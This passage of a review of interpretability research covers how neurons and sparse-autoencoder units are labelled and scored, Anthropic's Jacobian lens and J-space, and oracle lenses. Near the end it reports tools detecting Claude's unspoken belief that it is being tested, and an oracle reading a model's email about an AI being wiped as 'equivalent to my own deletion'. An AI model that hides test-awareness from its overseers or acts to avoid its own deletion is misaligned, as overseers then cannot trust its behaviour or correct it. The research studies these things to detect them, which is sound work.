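Concept activation vectors, a method that Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, let the researcher choose the category. To study stripes, a researcher collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then trains a probe to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary. The researcher can then measure how closely this vector aligns with the network's direction for a class such as zebras.

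Here the researcher starts with a label and builds a unit to fit it. As with any probe, a "striped" direction is therefore poor evidence that the network separates striped things from others. Researchers use control tasks to check for this problem. Räz adds that examples don't fix what a concept means, as Freiesleben's orange basketballs illustrated.

### Letting a model write the label

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to describe the neurons of another. Most later methods follow the same procedure. A program collects passages on which a unit fires strongly, and a labelling model reads them and writes a short description. A scoring model then receives the description and other passages, and predicts where the unit fires. The description's score depends on how well these predictions match the unit's real activations.

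The labelling model doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels, but its instructions contain assumptions. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reprints two widely used sets of instructions. According to one set, each neuron looks for "some particular thing", and the model has to complete a sentence that begins "the main thing this neuron does is find". A model with these instructions will probably name one thing, even if the unit responds to several.

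The other set of instructions comes with the unit's 20 strongest passages. Markers show the tokens on which the unit reaches more than 60 per cent of its maximum, but not the strengths themselves, so the model can't determine whether the unit is graded. If a researcher labelled the Golden Gate Bridge unit this way, the evidence would leave out its faint firings on other landmarks.

Labels written from such examples are often too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a hypothetical unit that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the available text follows "Hello", the labelling model will probably leave out that condition, and the label will still score perfectly when tested on the same text. The researchers also tested labels for units whose firing they could describe with an exact rule. About half the labels were nearly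 perfect. The others covered the text on which the unit fired but also, to varying degrees, text on which it did not.

### One unit and three labels

An invented example shows how much a label's apparent quality depends on the score. Suppose a unit fires on 200 of 10,000 tokens, and the label "food" is true of 400. They have 150 tokens in common. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give formulas for the usual scores, including these three:

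overlap = 150 / (200 + 400 − 150) = 0.33

precision = 150 / 400 = 0.375

recall = 150 / 200 = 0.75

Network Dissection uses the overlap ratio. Precision is the share of the unit's firings that are on food tokens, and recall is the share of food tokens on which the unit fires. Most of the unit's firings are on food, but it fails to fire on most food tokens.

Many tests use equal numbers of active and inactive tokens instead. The label correctly classifies 75 per cent of the active tokens and 97.4 per cent of the inactive ones (all but 250 of 9,800). Its accuracy on the balanced test is the average of the two, about 86 per cent.

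The balanced test hides the label's main fault, which is that it applies to too many inactive tokens. In the full text, it applies to 150 active tokens and 250 inactive ones. In a test with 100 active and 100 inactive tokens, it would apply to about 75 active tokens and only two or three inactive ones.

Suppose a unit has two candidate labels, "fruit" and "groceries". "Fruit" is true of 100 tokens, and the unit fires on all of them. "Groceries" is true of 800 tokens, including those 100, but the unit fires on none of the other 700.

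| Label | Tokens it is true of | Shared with the unit | Overlap | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Food | 400 | 150 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 86% |
| Groceries | 800 | 150 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 84% |

"Fruit" has the highest overlap but the lowest balanced accuracy. Changing the label from "food" to "groceries" nearly halves the overlap but lowers balanced accuracy by only two points. A researcher trying to find out which category the unit stands for would therefore reach a different answer with each score. Ordinary accuracy on all 10,000 tokens would be even less useful, because a label that applied to no tokens would score 98 per cent and "food" only 97 per cent.

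Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores that measure how well a label fits a unit. They started with labels that fitted well, then either randomly removed half the cases each label covered or added random cases until it covered twice as many. A good score should fall after either change. Only five passed both tests: overlap, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, and the area under the precision-recall curve. When coverage doubled, balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54 per cent of units, and recall never fell.

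The failures occur mainly with units that fire rarely. In simulations where units fired on more than a tenth of inputs, every score except recall responded to the extra cases. But SAE training produces units that rarely fire, so the weaker scores are least reliable for the units researchers most often label.

In a second test, on units whose function the researchers already knew, correlation was best at identifying the right label. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores using the full range of activations did somewhat better than scores that first divide activations into on and off. They suggest that this division throws away information, and that it is hard to find one threshold that suits every unit.

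### Clarity, detection and faithfulness

Boggust and colleagues used six scores, of which three represent the main approaches.

To measure *clarity*, a language model writes texts that fit the label, and researchers check whether these activate the unit more strongly than random texts do. A score of 0 means no better than chance, 1 means that every written text beats every random one, and 0.70 means that a written text beats a random one about 85 per cent of the time. Labels that are too broad score low, but labels that are too narrow can still score high. "Fruit" would score very well because texts about fruit reliably activate the unit, even though half its firings are on other things.

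*Detection* works in the opposite direction. A language model reads 50 passages that activate the unit and 50 random ones, and judges whether each fits the label. The score is balanced accuracy, so it penalises labels that are too narrow but can miss ones that are too broad. It can also miss a label that is wrong in an unusual way, because a random sample will seldom include anything like the coffin examples that showed the coffee unit's label was wrong.

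*Faithfulness* measures how well a label describes the unit's effects. The model continues ten random texts with the unit switched off, then with the unit set to 1, 10 and 100 times its highest recorded value. A second model rates whether the continuations fit the label. The score compares the best result from the three strengths with the result when the unit is off. A label can therefore get a high score from a strength that the unit never reaches by itself. It can also get a low score despite correctly describing what activates the unit, if the unit detects something in the input rather than making the model write about it.

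Comparing the three scores helps show what is wrong with a label. For example, a label that is too broad may score poorly on clarity but not on the other two. All three scores still depend on a language model's understanding of the label, so they may not reveal a misunderstanding that the labelling and scoring models share.

### A structured language for labels

Ordinary language makes some of these faults hard to see, because a phrase such as "references to time" could mean many things. Boggust and colleagues therefore designed a small language for labels, which they call semantic regexes. (A regular expression, or regex, is a formula that programmers use to search for patterns in text.) Its main parts are:

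| Part | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | an exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | anything in a range of meaning | "red", "blue" |
| Context | a pattern, but only within a given subject | "Green" in "Green Party" but not in "green apple" |

Labels can also put parts in sequence, include alternatives or make a part optional. A unit that fires on times followed by "p.m." has the label `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

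In this language, a label for the coffee unit would have to specify whether it meant the string "coff", forms of the word "coffee", or anything to do with coffee, which an English label can leave open. The language can't express degrees of matching, however, so even a graded unit must get a label with a boundary. It also doesn't ensure that a unit has a single content. One label in the study is clothing or the name "Ernest", the kind of "or" that Fodor worried about.

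GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored labels for units from three SAEs, 100 per layer. The table gives the average scores for the better of two free-text methods, then for the structured labels.

| SAE | Clarity | Detection | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, about 25,000 units | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.52 / 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 2B, about 16,000 units | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.49 / 0.38 |
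| Gemma 2 2B, about 65,000 units | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.40 / 0.28 |

Boggust and colleagues describe the structured labels as on par with free text. That is fair for clarity, but the better free-text method had a higher average than the structured labels in 17 of the 18 comparisons across the six scores. The structured labels beat the other free-text method on clarity for all three SAEs.

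For free-text labels, clarity is much lower in the larger Gemma dictionary than in the smaller one, while detection is almost the same. One would expect this if the larger dictionary has narrower units but the labels are no more specific. A study that reported only detection would not have shown the difference in clarity.

Structured labels were more consistent than free-text labels. When the labelling model was given different samples of the same unit's examples, it produced an identical structured label 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent for one free-text method and 0 per cent for the other. This is partly because the structured language is smaller and has fewer ways to say the same thing, and a label can be consistent but still wrong.

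Twenty-four AI experts also used each label to write three phrases that should activate the unit and one near miss that should not. The structured labels worked as well as the free-text labels or better for 9 of the 12 units. One free-text label correctly named the phrase "expected to" but added that it often indicates anticipation. Because of this addition, a participant wrote a near miss that contained the phrase without anticipating anything, but it strongly activated the unit. The short label "days of the week" led people to write single words such as "Monday", which barely activated the unit because it responded more strongly to full sentences.

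### Passing the test without the label

A label's score is informative only if doing well on the test requires the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that a language model can do well on a common test called fuzzing without it. In fuzzing, a language model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the label.

Chen examined stored results for 500 GPT-2 units on Neuronpedia, a public website that lists units and their labels. In 91.3 per cent of the passages that activated a unit, the unit fired most strongly on the centre token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the centre token had a mark reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, and a rule that only counted the marks reached 0.969. Language models that had the labels reached only 0.838.

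The language models did worse than the rules, so they can't have used these shortcuts fully, and they may not have used them at all. Chen also built passages without the clue from position. On these, one scoring model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations of 49 units, but at only 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the units. The labels therefore contained information about the units, though far from enough to predict their activations precisely.

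A label can also legitimately pass a detection test without identifying its unit. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined an existing set of labels in which 101 units shared the label "plural nouns". The label could score well for each unit, because testing it on random passages doesn't show whether it separates that unit from the other 100. The paper proposes dividing a label's detection score by the number of units that share it, here 101. It also proposes a more demanding test, in which a judge uses the label to distinguish a unit's examples from those of the most similar units.

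The 101 units may share a label because they respond to different kinds of plural noun that the labelling model did not distinguish. Or the SAE may have split a single category into arbitrary pieces. More precise labels would then name those pieces, and the penalty would count a fault in the dictionary against the label.

### When the materials change

A unit's label can change with the image collection used to assign it, even if the network stays the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared the labels that the same units received with two image collections. Of 123 units, 69 received very different labels. Methods that choose labels from a fixed list are especially prone to this, because changing the collection can also change the list.

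Letting people choose their own words doesn't entirely avoid the problem. In an early study, *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed five people photographs of 12 bird species, with highlights marking the regions that activated a unit. The researchers had trained five units for each species to reproduce the decisions of a much larger network. The participants sorted the highlights into groups and named each group, without knowing which unit each highlight came from.

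The participants agreed rather well. When the researchers matched each of one person's groups with at most one of another's, 78 per cent of the highlights that both had named fell into matching groups. Allowing one group to match several smaller ones raised this to 91 per cent, so much of the disagreement was about how finely to divide the birds. For example, one person's "wing" covered what another called "open wing" and "body". These figures don't correct for chance, so two people who each put nearly everything in one large group would also seem to agree.

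The groups matched the units less well. On average, only about half of a unit's highlights fell into the group that a person used most often for that unit. The participants may have agreed because they all see birds as having eyes, wings and tails, not because the network divides birds that way.

More recent work on language models has mostly measured how stable the scores are. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled units from Pythia 160M and the larger Apertus 8B. They varied the collection of text, the random sample of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label, one at a time. For each they calculated

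stability = variation between units / (variation between units + variation within units)

A value of 1 means each unit's score stays the same when the conditions change. A value near 0 means a unit's score under one condition gives almost no information about its score under another. The estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. The table gives the values for Pythia, then Apertus. In the simulation test, a model uses the label to predict how strongly the unit fires on each token.

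| What changed | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.03 / 0.16 |
| Random sample of examples | 0.18 / 0.07 | −0.02 / −0.05 |
| Labelling model | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.44 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.93 |

Changing the labelling model mattered much less than choosing different examples from the same text. The ten units with the best detection or simulation scores on one random sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as they would by chance. This variation did not show in the average scores. For example, Pythia's average detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text.

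Some instability is reasonable when the text changes, because a unit that responds to computer code may rarely activate on Wikipedia. But scores also shifted between two collections of general web text. Stability can also be low if all the labels are about equally good, because there are then few lasting differences to find.

The labels stayed similar in meaning, by an automatic measure, even when their scores changed a lot, so this study doesn't replicate Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding in language models. But the changes in score mean that one test on one sample is poor evidence that a particular unit has a good label.

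### When labelling models agree

A label might seem more trustworthy if several models independently give it to the same unit. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system on this idea in *DECODE* and applied it to 16,384 SAE units from Gemma 2 9B. Versions of Llama, GPT and Gemini each labelled every unit. The system splits the labels into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings and calculates how much the three models agree.

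Suppose one model writes "airport codes" and "travel", another writes "names of airports", and the third writes "groups of three capital letters". Each model has one vote, which it divides equally among its phrases. The group about airports gets half a vote from the first model and one from the second, for a total of 1.5. Because only two of the three models contribute to the group, this total is halved to 0.75. The other phrases are not grouped with any others, so they score zero. Dividing 0.75 by the number of models gives an agreement of 0.25.

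If the unit also fires on "NBA" and "FBI", the third model's label is right, not the majority's. Kim and colleagues recognise that models can share biases, so they also give each label three scores and have people review a selection of units. They don't report how often the models agreed overall.

Three researchers with experience of SAEs used the system to diagnose the units. Each judged between 85 and 106 units, and a simple classifier extended their judgements to the rest. By this method, between 45 and 51 per cent of the units had good labels. Most of the others seemed to have no coherent pattern to describe, so a better labelling model would not have helped.

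These percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the diagnoses with a reference set that one of them prepared with help from a language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers' judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the classifier's scored only between 0.23 and 0.29. The researchers also differed over how strict to be when deciding whether a unit had a good label or no pattern.

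One unit fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activated a second unit. Each label seemed accurate on its own, and only comparing the two units revealed the arbitrary exception. It resembles the missing "short" that Chanin and colleagues found.

Agreement between the models could also mislead the people checking them. One researcher usually read the models' shared phrases before the examples. For one unit, the shared phrase was "missing". The researcher looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label, but later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. This researcher reversed three judgements in this way. The other two researchers, who usually formed their own idea from the examples first, didn't have this problem.

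### Whether the network learned "airplane"

Bau and colleagues reported that a network trained to recognise scenes had learned the concept "airplane", which helped it recognise airfields and hangars. The training labels named scenes, not the objects in them, so the network seems to have formed this category by itself.

Räz objects that someone had to interpret the unit's activity to reach this conclusion. The same region of a photograph fits many descriptions, and the network may detect "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where a person sees an airplane. Räz considers this a version of Quine's problem about "gavagai".

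The word "airplane" comes from a person, but it isn't an arbitrary label, because competing descriptions of the unit lead to different predictions. If the unit stands for airplanes, it should fire on a wooden biplane but not on a chrome towel rail. Switching it off should also make the network worse at recognising airfields, but not kitchens. A label that correctly predicts new activations and the results of new interventions has some support, regardless of who proposed it or what concepts they needed to think of it.

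The tests support the label only for the cases they cover. Success with biplanes and towel rails doesn't show whether the unit responds to a drone or a paper plane as it does to an airplane, or whether its responses have a sharp boundary anywhere.

As a partial remedy, Räz proposes combining methods that have different weaknesses. Concept activation vectors depend on the examples the researcher chooses. Feature visualisation, which constructs an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, depends on how that image is constructed. If both methods support the label "airplane", it is more credible than if only one does.

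The methods are not fully independent, however, because a person chooses the examples for one and interprets the image from the other. Three labelling models trained on much of the same text have a similar weakness. Räz also suggests testing the methods on artificial images where the researcher controls the intermediate concepts as well as the final classes. A researcher could test the two descriptions directly with images of airplanes that aren't shiny tubes and shiny tubes that aren't airplanes.

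## Whether the network puts its own states into words

So far, people or labelling models have supplied all the labels. But a language model has its own vocabulary and scores every token in it before producing the next one. If training has tied some internal states to particular tokens, researchers could read a label off the network instead of writing one.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in Anthropic's Claude models using the Jacobian lens, a tool Anthropic published in July 2026.

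### How the lens works

Slightly changing one token's activation at a middle layer changes the final-layer activations at that token and at later ones. If the change is small enough, doubling it doubles the effects, so a grid of numbers called a Jacobian can describe them. Each entry gives the effect of one number in the middle activation on one number in a final activation.

The researchers computed Jacobians for 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. They averaged them over the texts, over the tokens they changed, and over the tokens where they measured the effect, which gives one grid per layer:

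J = average of ∂(final activation at token t′) / ∂(activation at token t), for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h, the lens multiplies it by J, which estimates what h typically contributes to the final activations. It then applies the model's own output weights, W:

token probabilities = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the result and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The reading is the list of tokens with the highest probabilities.

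An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that every layer uses the same directions for the same words. The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) compares it with the Jacobian lens on Google's Gemma 3 4B, using the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens returns "spiders" from layer 21 of 34, but the logit lens returns "spider" only after layer 26.

The averaging is meant to distinguish a general tendency to produce a word from a single instance of producing it. In this invented example, direction A represents spiders and direction B represents "the first option". The table shows how much each raises the score for "spider" in three texts that offer a choice of animals.

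| Direction | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (spiders) | +2 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| B (the first option) | +6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

In text 1, the first option is a spider, so a lens made from that text alone would tie B to "spider" more strongly than it would tie A. Averaging across texts removes B's effect and keeps A's. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that, in general, the lens gives more weight to directions whose effects are both large and consistent across texts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the effects are concentrated in a small share of token pairs, many of which pair a token with itself, and treats the rest as noise.

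### The J-space

Multiplying W by J gives one direction, called a J-lens vector, for each token in the model's vocabulary. Together, these vectors resemble a dictionary whose labels come from that vocabulary.

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so a sum of enough of them could probably rebuild any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many can be added. Their J-space is the set of sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, each multiplied by a positive number. For example, 2 × "spider" + 0.5 × "legs" is in the J-space.

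The researchers split each real activation into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. They used 25 vectors because adding more typically helped no more than adding random directions. With 25, the J-space part never explained more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explained. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves that a direction chosen by this kind of averaging can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variation, so the small share is a finding about Claude and does not follow from the method.

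### Swapping Spanish for French

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages that were recognisably in one language but didn't contain its name. They measured how far the activations lay along the J-lens vectors for the true language and for another language, then swapped the two amounts. They left everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage.

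| Task | Without the swap | With "Spanish" and "French" swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | yes | yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first three kinds of question followed the swap on nearly every trial, but the swap had little effect on the last two tasks. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so a word's appearance there doesn't show that the model is using it for that task.

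The researchers made this swap only on the tokens of the question, so when the model continued the text, it may have picked up the language again from the passage. An experiment on line lengths is harder to explain this way because the swap covered every token. Claude can continue a text with fixed line lengths and break each line at about the right place, so it must keep track of the number of characters. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the forties for the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

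### What the model can do without it

The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each token, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each, over a range of layers. They left in place the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the test would not just stop the model from giving its answer.

Even with the heaviest suppression, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematical problems dropped much less when it could write out its working, presumably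 because the intermediate results were then written down.

These results suggest that the network can report on a small part of its state and use it for flexible reasoning, while most of its processing doesn't involve that part. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of whatever information the brain makes available to many of its specialised systems at once. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

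The line between flexible and automatic tasks is less clear than this suggests. Few people would call answering exam questions automatic, but it survived suppression, while recalling trivia without a list of options did not. Gurnee and colleagues propose that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then automatic tasks would not need it by definition. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need it.

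### Whether the small part does the work

If the J-space is special, it should matter more than other parts of the activation that carry the same information. To test this, the researchers averaged activations from texts about each concept to find a direction for it without using the lens. They split each direction into a J-space part and a remainder, then swapped one part at a time.

| What they swapped | Model names the new item | Model reaches the new conclusion |
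|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the independent direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

In the first column of results, the model was told to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. A swap counted as a success if the new item was among the five likeliest answers. The second column covers questions with an unstated intermediate step, where the new answer had to be the likeliest. The J-space part accounted for only about 7 per cent of the independent direction's variance in the first test and 10 to 15 per cent in the second. When the researchers held the J-space part fixed and swapped the remainder, the success rate fell from 28 per cent to 6 per cent.

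Part of this advantage comes from how the lens works. It selects directions that have large, consistent effects on the model's output, so it is unsurprising that they change the model's answers more than other directions do. This selection does not so easily explain why swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6, since neither number is the word that the vector promotes.

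The vector for "spider" might also contain a little of the vector for "8". Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with two colleagues. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) reports that the tests with several languages and with misspelt words worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose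 directions are closely related. He still thinks models store intermediate results in a shared space, but considers the J-space only an approximation of it.

The shared space should also let the model use one concept in many ways, as Evans's generality constraint requires. Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts such as "France" and "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and did the same for months, animals and numbers. The model ranked the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. At ordinary strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number words may not match how it represents numbers.

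### Words for any activation

The lens ranks the whole vocabulary for every activation, so it always returns words, even when the activation has nothing to do with any of them. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an online account of trying the lens on a much older model, shows how misleading this can be. After its authors kept only the largest values, their lens seemed to beat its rivals at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different words ever ranked first across all their prompts, and all were generic filler. The authors attribute this to a few unusually large numbers in GPT-2's activations and describe it as one of their own mistakes.

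Claude's readings are clearly better than this. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" ranked first in the lens at several layers. Without such an instruction, the words the researchers were looking for almost never ranked first. The swaps are even stronger evidence, because exchanging two particular words changes the answer in the way you would expect from their meanings.

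But the researchers chose which words to swap, and swaps mostly failed for concepts that were only weakly present in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues also found readings that made no sense to them, and did not measure how often this happened. Nanda expects many false positives. The suppression experiments show that the vectors affect the model's output, but not that "spider" is the right label for any of them, because the experiments remove the ten most active vectors whatever words are attached to them.

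Even a relevant word can be the wrong label. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of animals that began with "shark", the lens returned "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" after the first word. Within a few items, nearly all 80 words on the list had appeared in the lens, including words the model hadn't read yet. The model was probably representing the topic, which the lens could only show as many separate animal names. When the listed words were unrelated, only about six appeared at once across all layers, and one or two at any single layer.

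In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and their colleagues similarly suggest that reading the J-space through tokens may inflate the estimate of 25 active concepts, because several of the words often describe aspects of the same thing.

The vocabulary also limits the possible labels. Claude has no single token for "blackmail", so when it read emails that created an opportunity for blackmail, the lens returned "black". That label would be as misleading as "coffee" was for the unit that responded to "coff".

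Many Chinese phrases are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, including ones that mean "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Nanda and his colleagues found these tokens in the lens when Qwen read puns, crossword clues and lines of verse. Steering against them made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, though Nanda calls the finding preliminary. He suspects that models trained mainly on English have similar states, which the lens cannot show because no single English token expresses them. If so, whether a state seems to have its own word depends partly on how engineers divided text into tokens.

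The lens can still correct an interpreter's mistaken label. Gurnee and colleagues describe an SAE unit that fired most strongly on scientific prose, such as a passage about neutron capture. Someone who read only those passages might label it "technical exposition". The lens returned "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the passages included hoaxes and April Fools' papers. When the researchers suppressed the unit during a staged test of Claude's behaviour, the number of responses calling the situation a test fell from 28 to 10 out of 50. Nanda warns that this kind of steering may only stop a model from using certain words. Even so, a researcher could have anticipated the drop from the label "fake" but not from "technical exposition".

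### States without a word

Most SAE units had no clear word in the lens. Excluding units that simply produce the next token, the share with a clear word peaked at about 15 per cent. Many of the others tracked details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. These units may still represent something definite, even though the lens can't label them.

The model can even use a property that has a name without that name appearing near the top of the lens's list. The researchers trained a probe for the past tense and removed the probe's J-space component. Sentences written in the past tense raised the probe's reading by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the list. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past, "past" rose in the list and the probe's reading barely changed. Something similar may explain why some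 of Cacioli's models had a jump at 10 in their geometry but not in their answers.

The lens returns almost nothing but noise in roughly the first third of Claude's layers. These layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words. Or the lens may fail there because it replaces all the later layers with a single linear step, an approximation that gets cruder as it covers more layers.

One experiment suggests that the model itself changes at about this depth. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, and varied the proportions in small steps. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other. From just over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to the first country and then switched abruptly to the second as the proportions changed. They measured this switch without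 the lens. With the most ambiguous mixtures, the activation in later layers leaned towards one country in some sentences and the other country in others, and was seldom in between.

In this case, the network turns a graded input into a sharply divided state. The J-space part became sharp somewhat earlier than the rest of the activation, but both eventually did, so sharp division isn't limited to states with words. Countries are also an easy case because no ordinary text contains a token halfway between "France" and "China", so the network may only have been pulling an unfamiliar input towards the nearest familiar one. Repeating the experiment with temperatures would show whether the network also divides a continuous property.

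### Describing activations in prose

Researchers can also train a model to describe activations in whole phrases. One kind, often called an activation oracle, learns to answer questions about another model's activations from examples with known answers. Researchers can measure its errors on similar questions, but not on the questions they most want to ask, because nobody knows the answers. The oracle might also infer the likely input text and answer from that, without detecting how the other model interpreted it.

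Anthropic's natural-language autoencoders don't need known answers. One network describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Because the two networks train together, they can develop a private code. For example, the first could learn to write "a rainy street" whenever the activation represents doubt, and the second could learn to rebuild that activation from the phrase. The rebuilt activation would then be accurate even though the description was false.

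Gurnee and colleagues tried to reduce this risk with what they call an oracle lens. They trained it in several steps:

- For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of these passages and adjusted the result to bring out what distinguished that word from the others.
- They trained one network to produce a direction of this kind for any phrase, and then fixed its weights.
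- They trained a second network, the oracle, to propose phrases for an activation. It earned a higher reward the better a sum of the phrases' directions, each with a positive weight, matched that activation.

Since the first network no longer changes, the oracle can't train it to use a private code. But the oracle can still produce a phrase whose direction fits for some other reason. On average, the phrases explained only 31 per cent of the variation in the rescaled activations. The researchers suspect that their method produces less invented content than natural-language autoencoders do, but they give no error rate for either.

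When Claude Haiku 4.5 read an email announcing when an AI system would be wiped, the oracle produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at the time stamp. When Haiku continued the text from that point, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago". The oracle's phrase may describe a real assessment that Haiku had not written down. But the oracle is itself a language model trained on human writing, so the phrase may also be what such a model would say about the email.

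Comparing methods is one way to look for inventions. Natural-language autoencoders had flagged 198 of about 94,000 points in Claude Opus 4.6's conversations as showing an unspoken belief that it was being tested. Gurnee and colleagues scored the same kind of belief with the Jacobian lens, using just the words "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words. When they compared a flagged point with an unflagged one, the flagged point scored higher about 85 per cent of the time. This agreement makes both methods more credible, but it isn't an accuracy rate, because nobody knows which flags were correct. Nanda adds that both methods depend on how the model represents words, so they could share some errors.

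The researchers also had an AI investigator use each tool to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six conversations. The investigator scored similarly with both tools on four of the conversations and better with natural-language autoencoders on the other two. But the reference answers came from the study that introduced those autoencoders, so an invented description could have counted as correct.

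In one of the two conversations, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and Claude replied in Russian. According to the autoencoder, Claude had represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The Jacobian lens returned no words related to Russia at those points. Either the autoencoder's description was false, or Claude represented the user's nationality in a form that the lens doesn't detect. To test this, a researcher could find a direction for "Russian speaker" without using either tool, remove it before "vodka", and see whether Claude still answers in Russian.

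## Finding categories that are not there, and how to check

An SAE always produces a dictionary and a labelling model always writes a label, even when the category is absent. To check how strongly the result supports the category's existence, a researcher can run the same procedure on something that lacks the category and see whether the result changes.

### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, the standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose readings predicted the emotional situations in the photographs. A scan covers so many spots that some will match any given pattern by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

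Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers that had the same average and spread. Then they trained SAEs on the random networks and had a language model label 100 units from each SAE. They scored the labels mainly with fuzzing, the test that Chen found a model can pass without the label.

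The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smallest models. In another control, each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so "dog" had a different vector each time. The scores then fell to about chance.

In an untrained network, one sparse autoencoder unit fired on "papers", and its label correctly named the word. A random network normally gives "papers" the same starting vector every time, so a sparse autoencoder can easily learn a unit for it. Texts containing "papers" are a real category, but the category comes from the input rather than from anything the network learned.

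Other labels added a category that was not there. A unit in a randomised network fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the labelling model described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

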